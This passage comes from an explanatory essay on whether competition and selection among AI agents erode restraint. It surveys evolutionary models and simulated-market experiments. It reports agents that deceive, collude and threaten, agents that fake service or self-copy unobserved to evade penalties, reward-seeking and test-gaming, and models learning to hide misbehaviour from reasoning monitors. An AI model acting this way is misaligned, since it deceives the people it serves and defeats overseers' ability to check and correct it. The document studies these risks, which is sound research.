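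Some weapons would also make ordinary defences useless. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk guessed there was about a 40% chance that someone could cause something like it. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that a galaxy full of independent civilizations will almost inevitably produce a disaster of this kind unless it has extremely effective government. If 1,000 civilizations each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. These probabilities are invented, but with any constant yearly chance above zero, the total risk approaches certainty over time.

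The case for defence is weakest for the near future. Wiblin points out that humanity lives on one planet, whose position an enemy could predict billions of years ahead, and so is not a prepared defender. Some military analysts think the attacker has the advantage in space conflicts near Earth. A lasting advantage for defence would also protect whatever growth maximizers had already taken. If the first settlers of a galaxy can keep it forever, agents with latitude need to keep up while it is being settled.

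### Whether competition produces cooperation

Some people think those who worry about ruthless competition underrate cooperation. Kindness, fairness and loyalty evolved among humans under fierce competition, because groups whose members worked together could beat individuals who fought alone. People then turned these tendencies into simple rules, such as not stealing, since nobody can calculate in every case whether stealing would benefit them. Competition among AI systems might produce similar rules.

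Optimists add that as one type of agent becomes common, the others gain more from learning to counter it or uniting against it, so a would-be conqueror has to be stronger than all its rivals together. Carlsmith agrees that competitiveness depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

This reasoning depends on conditions that AI systems may not meet. Cooperation is most valuable among agents of similar strength that deal with each other repeatedly. If one AI becomes far stronger than the others combined, it no longer needs partners. Very intelligent agents might also be able to calculate when betrayal is safe, so they would have less use for simple rules. And agents that each want only one thing, such as paperclips or staples, have less to trade than people, who want many things at different times.

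Critics also object that an agent can cooperate without valuing cooperation. Suppose working together is worth 3 a year to an agent, while betraying its partner would bring in 20 once and end the relationship. A calculating agent will cooperate while it expects at least seven more years of business, and betray its partner once it expects fewer. A loyal agent will keep cooperating even then. Before that point the two behave identically, so others can't tell them apart by a long record of cooperation. If calculating agents are better at judging when to betray, competition could even favour them over loyal ones.

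Cooperation among AI agents might also leave humans out. Companies keep contracts and protect their reputations without being good for everyone, and humans have cooperated closely with one another while treating other animals badly. Carlsmith accepts that cooperation may be useful enough to survive intense competition but doubts that it would extend to the weak. When an audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy preferences in proportion to the money behind them. A market full of AI systems could work very well for its participants without benefiting people who had nothing to sell.

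A formal model partly supports both the optimists and their critics. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) studies agents that choose whom they deal with. In this model, some mixtures of selfishness and concern for overall efficiency can prevail over either in pure form, because they sustain efficient cooperation and still protect agents from exploitation. But when agents can't see each other's preferences, the mixture that keeps its advantage includes parochialism, or selfishness on behalf of one's own group. AI systems with preferences like these could treat one another generously and still have no reason to share anything with people.

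## Natural selection among AI systems

Models of how preferences spread assume that agents that earn more leave more copies of themselves. AI systems don't breed, so this reasoning applies to them only if something else makes successful types multiply.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave a short list of conditions for natural selection that doesn't depend on genes. The members of a population must differ, they must pass on their differences, and those differences must affect how many copies each member leaves. No member has to want copies of itself. AI systems could meet these conditions in three settings:

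- **Training.** In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts vary, and the new weights carry the successful habits forward. Selection here acts on habits within one model.
- **Deployment.** Companies offer many models, give more chips to the popular ones and build successors from them. Selection here acts on lineages, which are families of systems that share weights or a training recipe and pass on their behaviour.
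- **Self-copying.** An agent might move its weights to other machines and earn the money to run them. Its copies would inherit its behaviour almost perfectly, and further training would make some of them different.

Developers choose how to score AI systems in training, and they and their customers choose which lineages to expand. An agent that copies itself needs nobody's approval, so selection among such agents would favor whichever ones are good at spreading.

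Exact copying also limits selection. Identical copies of a model can't evolve, however long they compete, until someone retrains some of them. Until then, selection can only change how common each existing lineage is.

### Selection during training

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection closely enough that developers can predict some of its results with an equation from population genetics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning began and how far its rewards exceeded those of the alternatives. The behaviour's odds grow faster when this advantage is larger. A behaviour that starts in 1% of attempts and doubles its odds every hundred steps will appear in more than half of attempts after 700 steps and in 99% after 1,400.

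The developers fitted a matching equation for rewards to a single training run, and its predictions for 318 runs correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. They could also predict whether a particular misbehaviour would spread or die out under a different reward.

Latitude could die out in the same way. Suppose a model initially declines the highest-scoring act half the time, and its odds of declining fall by 1% with each training step. After 500 steps, it will decline less than 1% of the time. But a grader that gave high scores to such restraint would make it more common, so whether training removes latitude depends on what developers reward.

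Developers may have less control over why a model behaves well. A reward-seeker is a model that maximizes its own score by working out what its grader will reward and doing that, whether or not it is what anyone wanted. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

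If a model gets 10,000 practice attempts at one task, it can practice a trick that works only on that task every time. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, it can practice each such trick at most 100 times, but it can still practice working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000.

A toy model called *Physics of RL* treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not. Each approach has its own skill level and learning speed, and improvements on one task partly carry over to others. On a single task, reward-seeking takes over if it starts out more successful or improves much faster. Training on more tasks speeds up the learning of whatever carries over well. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to take over, but in the model it can do so even if it starts out very rare, given enough variety.

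The author warns that some of the assumptions are unrealistic, including that learning to do a task directly never helps a reward-seeker do it. A reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well from task to task and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore favour many kinds of general habits, and doing what the user meant could be one of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that good motivations can do almost as well in training as any others if developers use techniques like inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to disobey.

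Reinforcement learning can evidently produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't always do so. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions were more inclined to do what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

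Success in training is also not enough for selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* counts a pattern of thinking as selected only if it goes on to have influence in deployment. A model with excellent scores is therefore not selected if its developer refuses to release it.

### Whether competition makes AI selfish

The best-known argument that selection will favour dangerous AI comes from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who published it in 2023. He argues that because companies and armies compete, they will hand over more and more work to AI agents and keep the ones that get the best results. Those may well be agents that deceive people and gather power. An agent that puts effort into its own spread will tend to outnumber one that puts the same effort into helping humans, just as species that help other species at their own expense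 usually lose out. Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it.

Hendrycks doubted that the processes usually thought to have made animals kind would protect people from AI. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems will resemble one another more than they resemble humans. Animals also return favours, but people may soon have little to offer that an AI can't get more easily elsewhere. Hendrycks therefore recommended designing AI agents' motivations carefully, limiting what the agents may do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

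The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that choosing between AI systems is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection in the wild. Wolves that feared people avoided them, and breeders kept the friendly, obedient animals. They argue that AI developers can also plan ahead and select for docility, even in a fiercely competitive market. They agree with Hendrycks that competition between AI systems could be very dangerous if the systems reproduced without human supervision.

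The comparison with breeding is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfish AI, but only partly reassuring. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, because some customers wanted them, and bulldogs that struggle to breathe, because customers liked flat faces. An army might want an AI that shows no restraint toward its enemies. A company might want one that its own customers trust and that takes as much as it can from everyone else. Breeders also select on what they can see. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write code that passes only the specific tests they face, or play down problems in their work, to score well.

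Another objection is that language models lack the drives that make evolved creatures dangerous. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that organisms want to survive because they constantly have to maintain themselves, and natural selection eliminated those that lacked this drive. A language model answers other people's prompts and gets its goals from them, so it has no drive of its own to survive or dominate. This is a fair description of a chatbot, but it is less reassuring about an agent that has to earn money to keep its servers running. A population of such agents would start to acquire the history of selection that Heylighen says language models lack.

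Neither Hendrycks's argument nor these replies are quantitative. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who predicted catastrophe from AI had no formal model of how it would happen, unlike people who warn about epidemics or climate change. Anyone who builds a model must at least specify how much help an AI gives, what it loses by helping and who helps it in return.

### Helping people as insurance

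Lo and Zhao (2026) built such a model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. The population consists of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between a few months and a year. In each cycle, an instance either serves people, for example by running public-health services, or spends everything it earns on making more instances. Each lineage has its own probability of serving people, which new instances inherit.

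Occasionally a failure, such as a flaw in the shared weights or a power shortage, hits a whole lineage at once, and the instances need repair before they can continue. People do much of this repair, and they may prefer to repair the instances that served them.

The model uses these quantities:

- **p** is the chance of a shared failure in any one cycle.
- **c** is the fraction of an instance's resources that serving uses up.
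- **s** is how accurately people target their help. They help an instance that served with probability s and one that didn't with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 targeting is perfect, and at s = ½ people help at random. Lo and Zhao also define **r** = 2s − 1, which runs from 0 to 1.
- **B** is the reward people give in normal cycles to the instances they help, as a fraction of an instance's normal growth.
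- **a** is the lineage's capacity to repair itself, divided by people's capacity to repair it.

Theorem 1 gives the share of instances that serve in the lineage with the fastest long-run growth. If people help at random, the share is zero. If their targeting is better than random and rB is at least as large as c, every instance serves, because the extra reward covers what serving uses up. In the remaining cases the share is

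p(1 + (1 − s)B) ÷ (c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s) ÷ r − (1 − p)a ÷ r,

where a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1.

Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of service as insurance, which rises when failures are more common and falls when serving is more burdensome. Leakage is the loss of incentive to serve when people repair instances that never served, since those instances get the protection anyway. Substitution is the loss of incentive to serve when a lineage can repair itself.

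As an example of the hedge, suppose the chance of failure is 2% per cycle, serving slows growth by 10% in normal cycles, targeting is perfect, and there are no rewards or self-repair. A lineage that never serves grows fastest until the first failure and then disappears, because nobody repairs it. A lineage that always serves gets full repairs but grows more slowly in every normal cycle. The best rate of service is 0.02 ÷ 0.1, or 20%. Over 100 cycles with two failures, a lineage that serves at this rate ends up about 1.5 times as large as one that serves half as often, and about 170 times as large as one that always serves.

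A lineage that never serves is like a bettor who stakes everything on every toss. Serving benefits a lineage even though it reduces growth in most cycles.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair ÷ human repair | Reward in normal cycles | Share of instances that serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | None | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | None | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | None | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | None | 0% |
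| 90% | 0 | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 0 | 10% | 89% |
| 90% | 0 | 12.5% | 100% |

Service disappears once accuracy falls below about 86%, even if the lineage depends on people for every repair. It also disappears once the lineage's own repair capacity exceeds about 20% of people's, even if people never make a mistake. At 90% accuracy, that limit falls to about 6%.

Rewards in normal times are far more effective than repairs after failures. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth an eighth of an instance's normal growth raises the share from 8% to 100%. Repairs are a weak incentive because failures are rare. If instances serve in a fifth of cases and give up a tenth of their resources each time, the lineage's normal growth falls by 2%, which equals the chance of a failure. Without rewards, selection in the model never favors a larger total sacrifice than that.

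The insurance also depends on instances choosing independently, so that some have served whenever a failure comes. But copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation. If a whole lineage always acts together, then with the same numbers, selection favours constant service if people target with at least 99.4% accuracy, and no service otherwise.

### How the incentive can disappear

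Lineages may gain more by repairing themselves than by serving people who repair them. In Lo and Zhao's model, when lineages can invest in their own repair capacity, selection favours whichever option gives more protection for the same resources. Suppose a lineage can spend 1% of its growth either on serving people, which gets 10 damaged instances repaired, or on backup systems, which save 9. The best policy is to serve people. If better technology raises the 9 to 11, the best policy switches completely to backup systems, and service falls to zero at once.

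The AI population can also outgrow human repair capacity without any new technology. If people can carry out only a limited number of repairs, each instance gets a smaller share as the population grows. A population whose self-repair starts at 5% of human repair capacity will pass the 20% limit soon after it quadruples. This doesn't happen if a single repair fixes every instance, as a software patch may. The loss is permanent only if the AI population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, later failures can shrink the population and make service worthwhile again.

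People may also stop directing their help to the systems that have served. Checking which systems have served takes time and money, while everyone can enjoy the benefits of the service. If the benefits are entirely public, people who don't check always do better than those who do, and in the model the checkers eventually disappear. If checkers keep some of the benefit, the outcome depends on how many checkers there are.

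Suppose checking makes a person worse off by 1 unit, constant service by AI would make them better off by 100, and a tenth of this benefit goes only to people who check. If everyone checks perfectly, instances serve 20% of the time, so a checker's private benefit is 2 and checking is worthwhile. If only 80% check and the rest help at random, overall accuracy falls to 90% and service falls to 8%. The private benefit is then about 0.8, too little to justify checking, so more people stop. Once fewer than 71% check, service ends. In this example, people keep checking only if at least 83% do so at the start.

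In the model, people inherit the habit of checking from their parents, which is a strange way to represent a decision that a government or company could make quickly. But the free-rider problem is realistic, because an AI developer that pays for careful tests of its suppliers' agents also protects competitors that don't test anything.

Having some AI instances serve people may also not be enough. In the model, AI that serves people makes the human population grow and AI that doesn't makes it shrink, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If the two effects are equally strong and can grow without limit, people need at least half of all instances to serve them, far more than the 20% that perfect targeting produced. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point with moderately capable self-repair, and in 52% of them the human population was growing securely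 within ten human generations. Chance determined which runs reached that outcome. In one run, five early failures slowed the AI population's growth long enough for people to gain an advantage, but in another, a single early failure did not.

People are safer if AI systems can't repair themselves at all. As the human population shrinks, people carry out fewer repairs, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. In the model, this keeps the AI from driving people to extinction.

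### Restraint after control ends

People currently decide which systems to run, so they can refuse to expand the ones that don't serve them without waiting for failures. Lo and Zhao examine a penalty that removes a fraction of the copies of any agent judged self-directed. Two other types of agent can respond to this penalty without serving anyone. One spends resources on appearing to serve people, and the other spends them on copying itself where nobody is checking.

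In one example, serving reduces an agent's growth by 10%, faking service reduces it by 15%, and escaping reduces it by 20%, and people misjudge one agent in ten. With a penalty of 10%, openly self-directed agents grow fastest. At 30%, agents that really serve grow fastest. At 90%, fakers grow fastest because they are never penalized, while agents that really serve are still penalized one time in ten. Agents that really serve grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

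Lo and Zhao cite evidence for the danger of overly strong penalties. In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues penalized AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

Even real restraint may not last once human control ends. Agents that people selected for service then compete with any remaining self-directed agents, and only current incentives matter. Suppose people help agents at random and don't reward service, and agents that always serve leave 5% fewer copies than self-directed rivals in every normal cycle. After 50 such cycles, the ratio of serving agents to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value. A serving lineage that started with 99% of the population would lose its majority after about 90 cycles, or about 22 years if each cycle lasts three months.

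This erosion requires variation. If control has removed every self-directed agent, the population settles on the least helpful type that remains, and becomes less helpful only if an even less helpful type appears. Developers who retrain their systems several times a year would create many chances for that to happen.

### Machines that build machines

The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes studied a related danger in 2024. In their model, profit-seeking companies use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Machines that shift production toward their own kind can then displace machines that produce efficiently.

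A small bias toward building machines like itself could be enough for one type of AI to outnumber another. Suppose a factory's most profitable plan is to spend 20% of output on new machines, but its AI manager spends 21% on machines like itself. If the two types start out equally common and their stocks grow by 20% and 21% a cycle, the biased type will be more than twice as common after 100 cycles. The factory sells only about 1% fewer goods at first, so its owner might never notice the loss.

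Ely and Szentes ask how far competition between companies can prevent this, while Lo and Zhao look for protection in AI systems' need for human repairs. Profit is the more dependable incentive in ordinary business, because an owner who discovers the bias has an immediate reason to replace the manager. But the profit incentive protects only the owner's interests. The purchasing agent that spares a struggling supplier also lowers its owner's profit, so an owner looking for biased managers could easily remove it too.

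### Service and moral latitude

These models represent agents that serve people, and neither includes an agent with moral options. Service resembles latitude in one respect, because an agent that serves gives up some of its growth for somebody else. The equations would be the same if the agent gave up that growth to spare a rival or fund a public project, but whether it got anything in return would change.

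That depends on who benefits. An AI that waits for human approval pleases the people who can restart it after a failure, so this use of latitude fits the model well. The purchasing agent pleases a supplier who has no say over its servers, while the client, who does, has paid 2% more than necessary. For that agent, targeting is no better than random and may be worse, and under Theorem 1 its generosity will disappear. Sparing a rival looks even less promising, since the rival may recover and take the agent's customers.

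The model also understates how well agents with latitude would do in one way, because it fixes how often each lineage serves and the resources each act of service uses. An agent with moral options can exercise restraint only when it gives up little by doing so. If each act of service used 1% of an instance's resources instead of 10%, 60% accuracy would be enough to preserve some service, and 70% would be enough to make every instance serve. But people may not notice such small favours, so their accuracy could fall too.

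*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a similar model of selection for an agent that chooses between completing a task and pursuing a second objective. All instances in a cycle face the same conditions, and only those that choose the rewarded action are copied, so a lineage dies out if all its instances choose the other one. If people reward completing the task in 90% of cycles and pursuing the second objective in 10%, the fastest-growing lineage completes the task 90% of the time. A lineage that always completes the task has a 35% chance of surviving ten cycles. To an observer, the lineage that mixes its actions could look like an agent with latitude, because it sometimes passes up the action with the best average result.

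But a growth maximizer would do the same while it needed people to repair it, and stop once it could repair itself. An agent with latitude might keep serving people after that, as those worried about safety would want. The more extra service it provided, the faster selection would work against it. A lineage that gives up an extra thousandth of its growth each cycle would lose about a tenth of its size relative to a rival over 100 cycles, or 25 to 100 years by Lo and Zhao's estimate of a cycle's length.

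## Experiments in which AI agents compete

The models of markets, bargaining and selection require an assumption about how much an agent loses by holding back, which experiments can measure. Since 2024, researchers have put language models into simulated markets, elections and communities and recorded what happens.

Most of these experiments tested whether competition makes AI agents behave worse. The outcompetition argument also needs evidence that the agents that behave worse win. An agent under pressure may start lying to customers and still go bankrupt. Most of the bad behaviour in these studies is lying, collusion or abuse, which moral constraints forbid. There is much less evidence about agents that simply pass up a gain.

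### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win sales, votes and attention. In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them and gave their reasons. The model then learned from the pitch most of them preferred. The other tasks used campaign statements and posts about news articles. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the audience's reasons, and it gave larger gains on average.

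The trained models then competed against their untrained versions, and GPT-4o checked the messages against the facts. These are the results for the second version:

| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
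| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The gains also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

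Competing for an audience can make models more deceptive, but it is much less clear that deception won the contests. Only 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches were deceptive after training. Even if all of those won, the other pitches must have won almost 55% of their contests for the overall win rate to reach 55.9%, so most of the gain came from pitches that GPT-4o judged honest. On social media, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter.

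El and Zou report that gains and misconduct rose together in eight of ten comparisons, but each comparison covers only three versions of a model. A more direct test would be to train another model on the same feedback with every deceptive message removed, then have it compete against the original. If the honest model won just as often, companies would have no competitive reason to tolerate the deception.

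### Rival shopkeepers

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 leading models without training them to compete. It used Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents, usually four, run vending machines at the same location for a year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and sets its own prices. It can email its rivals and trade with them. Its score is its own profit, and its instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception.

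Over 20 simulated years, the agents sent one another 2,583 emails. An AI classifier, helped by a program that checked claims against the simulation's records, labelled 12.6% of them as misconduct. Two other AI judges labelled 11.5% and 10.4% as misconduct. About two-thirds of the flagged emails contained false statements of fact, and about a fifth involved collusion, such as a proposal that rival shopkeepers all charge $3 for water. The rest were manipulative or threatening.

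Agents were more likely to misbehave when they were short of stock, which multiplied the odds of misconduct by 1.58, and when the rival they were writing to had recently sent them a bad email, which multiplied the odds by 1.65. For an agent that would otherwise misbehave in 10% of its emails, either condition would raise the rate to about 15%.

An agent that is running out of stock has more to gain by misleading its rivals, since it may need supplies from them. It may also be too busy to check its facts. The effect of low stock is uncertain, because it shrank and became statistically inconclusive when the other judges labelled the emails. The effect of receiving a bad email held up better, including when Li and colleagues compared each agent with its own usual behaviour.

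If bad emails do provoke more bad emails, restraint could disappear from a market without any restrained agent going bankrupt, because the agents already there would start sending bad emails too. In these simulations, however, the odds of misconduct fell by about 10% every 30 days.

To see whether more capable models behaved worse, Li and colleagues ranked 12 of the models by the profit each made when it ran a business alone. The correlation between this rank and the rate of misconduct was −0.07, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The ranking comes from runs without rivals, so it can't show whether lying to rivals was profitable. The models earned less on average in competition ($1,447) than alone ($3,076), but Li and colleagues don't attribute the difference to misconduct.

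A better test would compare the same model's results in different years to see whether it earned more when it lied more. That comparison would still need care, because a shortage of stock could cause both lies and low profits.

Some of the misconduct may not have been strategic. Summaries of the agents' reasoning were available for 218 of the bad emails, and only 33 confirmed a bad intention, mostly to collude, though the summaries may have left out some intentions. The agents also made 137 false claims about payments that they could have checked in their own bank records, which suggests carelessness rather than the ruthlessness that is supposed to give agents an advantage.

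### Bad behaviour that doesn't pay

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether unrestrained agents win. In the simulation, an agent reads about a news event and picks a meme about it to post to an online forum for points. Some of the memes are harmful, such as those with slurs or invented claims about a real person. When the agents needed to reach a target to survive, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average.

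The ten models then played a tournament. The three that chose harmful memes least often, in 22% to 23% of rounds, finished in the top three places. The two that chose them most often, in 88% and 92% of rounds, finished in the bottom two. Nine of the ten would have earned more if they had replaced every harmful meme with one of the better harmless ones.

The designers had decided in advance that harmful choices would score worse, which limits how much this result supports restraint. Harmful memes usually had the highest starting score, but moderators removed 30% of them, which made them the worse choice on average in every event. The agents knew that removal was possible but not how the scoring worked, and they seem to have overestimated how well harmful memes would score.

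An unrestrained agent is therefore not always a good maximizer. Suppose a harmless meme earns 100 points, while a harmful one earns 130 if it stays up and nothing if moderators remove it. If they remove 30% of harmful memes, a harmful meme earns 91 points on average, so a competent maximizer avoids it. If they remove only 10%, it earns 117, and the maximizer posts it. The tournament shows that reckless agents can lose, but a competent maximizer would have behaved well in it and would behave badly in a market with weaker moderation.

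The models also differed in ability. The bottom two were fairly small Gemma models, which might have lost to GPT-5.1 whatever they posted. In the middle of the table, Mistral Large chose harmful memes half the time and still beat two models that chose them 29% of the time.

Sakib and colleagues also conclude that removals don't deter agents, because agents chose harmful memes 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without one. But agents that post harmful memes more often also have more memes removed, so this gap would appear even if no agent reacted to removals.

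### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from a contest and change their own strategy. Two agents bid for a client's contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each had a private profile describing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said, while a separate auditor could see the profiles and counted the falsehoods. After a session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its instructions once. Some agents did this without guidance, while others were guided to favour either honest or misleading strategies.

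The table gives averages for the six models tested. The last row is for agents that rewrote their instructions without guidance.

| Condition | Contracts won | Sessions with at least one falsehood | Turns containing deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting, no mention of deception | 6% | 88% | 48% |
| Before rewriting, permission to deceive | 7% | 94% | 67% |
| After rewriting, no mention of deception | 37% | 94% | 63% |

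The second row casts doubt on Ying and colleagues' conclusion that competition drives agents toward deception because deception wins. Agents with permission to deceive did so in slightly more of their turns than the agents that had rewritten their instructions, yet they won hardly any contracts. Rewriting must therefore have helped agents in some way other than making them lie more often. Their lies may have become more believable, or their bids may have matched the client's request better.

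Agents guided toward honesty could also win. With rewritten instructions, an honesty-guided Gemini won every contract, while a deception-guided Kimi won 90%. But deception did better when agents used their new instructions in nine unfamiliar scenarios. Deception-guided versions of Gemini and Qwen won every time, while an honesty-guided Qwen won only two-thirds of the time. This may be the study's most worrying result. A likely reason is that a bidder can claim 20 years of experience for any contract, whereas a good honest bid depends on what the bidder can really do.

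The study covered only nine scenarios, though, and its honesty-guided agents were not very honest. By the auditor's count, Gemini and Kimi with honesty guidance still made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance, although the guided agents' claims were concentrated in fewer turns. The study therefore provides little evidence about how a truly honest bidder would do.

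The experiment also left out most of what makes lying risky, since the client can't check a bidder's claims and never finds out whether the winner can do the work. The paper calls deception evolutionarily stable, but a single rewrite can't establish that. Testing it would require introducing a few honest agents into a population of liars and seeing whether the honest ones died out.

### How a market can remove a trait it never priced

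In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), a population of twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to each agent. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

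One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other charged them 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that they wrote, and did not penalize mistakes. An agent's profit per round was therefore

100 − 500 × share of answers wrong

in the first market and

100 − tokens written

in the second. To break even, agents needed 80% accuracy in the first and no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. The average agent began far from either target and would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds.

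In a neutral control, agents earned and paid nothing, and each round reworded copies of other agents replaced two agents chosen at random. This showed what rewording did to the prompts without selection.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
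| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The control matters because rewording alone may have made the prompts more careful, but the rise to 67% was not statistically significant with ten runs. Compared with the control's final round, fines raised accuracy by 27 percentage points and token charges lowered it by 57.

The agents had no memory, got no feedback and didn't know how the market paid them, so they couldn't have planned this. Accuracy collapsed because the market charged for tokens, and a model that works through a multiplication step by step uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" saved money and spread, and the agents that inherited them mostly gave wrong answers.

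Population genetics has a simple approximation for this effect:

change in unpriced trait ≈ change in priced trait × (covariance of the two traits ÷ variance of the priced trait).

Latitude could disappear in the same way. Suppose that, among purchasing agents, every extra 100 tokens spent thinking about a deal goes with a 20-point higher chance of sparing a struggling supplier. If clients pick the agents that are cheapest to run, and average thinking falls by 150 tokens as a result, the chance of sparing a supplier will fall by about 30 percentage points. That could happen even if sparing the supplier cost the clients nothing and none of them objected to it.

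The link can also favour latitude. If agents that think about suppliers also make fewer ordering mistakes, clients who pay for accuracy will get more restraint without asking for it. Developers may also be able to weaken a harmful link, for example with a short rule against pressing suppliers in financial trouble, which takes fewer tokens to apply than a fresh moral discussion before every deal. Researchers could find out which way the link runs in a particular model by recording how often agents hold back in the same experiment.

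Lost traits may be hard to recover. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. If that founder's prompt had left out a useful instruction, only a chance rewording could have brought it back.

Results depend on the underlying model as well as the market. In an early study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which one player can give up resources to help another. The more successful half survived each generation and passed advice to newcomers. Cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only weakly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and collapsed with GPT-4o. Each population used one model, so the study doesn't show whether the Claude agents would have survived among GPT-4o agents. It also had no neutral control, so some of the change may have come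 from how the models reworded strategies.

### Values and the fate of a community

Ruthless agents might win against their neighbours but ruin the community they all depend on. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a community of 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o, with three factories. The factories produce at most 25 units of resources a day, and each resident needs about one to stay alive. Residents can work, share, explore, create new residents or attack one another.

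The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one value at a time, from a list of ten that psychologists use to study people. Removing either benevolence, meaning care for the people one deals with, or concern for security often made the population collapse quickly. Emphasizing power kept the population low, and power-seeking residents betrayed and deceived each other more. However, removing respect for tradition made the community more stable.

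Survival dropped abruptly when about a quarter of the residents lost their benevolence. An emphasis on power did the sharpest damage when about three quarters of the residents had it.

These results show that a community of ruthless agents can do badly, but they don't show that ruthlessness is bad for the individual agent. The rules favour attackers, because a successful attack eliminates the victim and gives the attacker everything the victim owned, while a failed attack has no direct penalty. A resident that attacks an equally rich neighbour has an even chance of doubling its resources. Ruthless residents could therefore outlast kinder ones while the whole population shrank. Counting the survivors of each type in the mixed communities would help to settle whether they do.

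In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) counted survivors by type in a simulation of a small group of hunter-gatherers, who could collect plants, hunt together, share food, rob and fight. Each run began with two agents of each of four types, and children inherited their parents' type. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents about their families. Reciprocal agents cared about those who cared about others, and universal agents cared about everyone. All the agents in the main experiments used GPT-5-mini, so no type had a better model.

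The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members after 80 steps.

| Conditions | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Little time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

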